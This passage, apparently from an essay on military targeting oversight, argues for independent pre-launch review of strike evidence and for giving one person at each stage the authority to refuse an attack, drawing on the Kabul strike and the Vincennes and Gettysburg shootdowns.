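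This approach suits mistakes like the Kabul strike, where the team had eight hours before launch and only seconds after it. Officers who had not spent the day following the car could have reviewed the evidence and asked what else the driver might be doing. They would have needed the original video, because people who read only the strike team's summary would probably have repeated its mistake.

Checks before launch cannot catch what happens afterwards. Suppose 15 of 20 wrongful attacks have the wrong target from the start, and the other 5 become wrongful because a civilian arrives during the flight. Perfect checks would prevent only the first 15.

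Spreading control among many people can also leave nobody feeling responsible for stopping an attack, as the shootdowns by the USS Vincennes and the USS Gettysburg suggest. An armed force that adds more checks should therefore give one person at each stage the authority to refuse an attack and the job of looking for reasons to do so. That person will need protection from the commander whose attack they delayed, especially if the target escapes and turns out to have been the right one.
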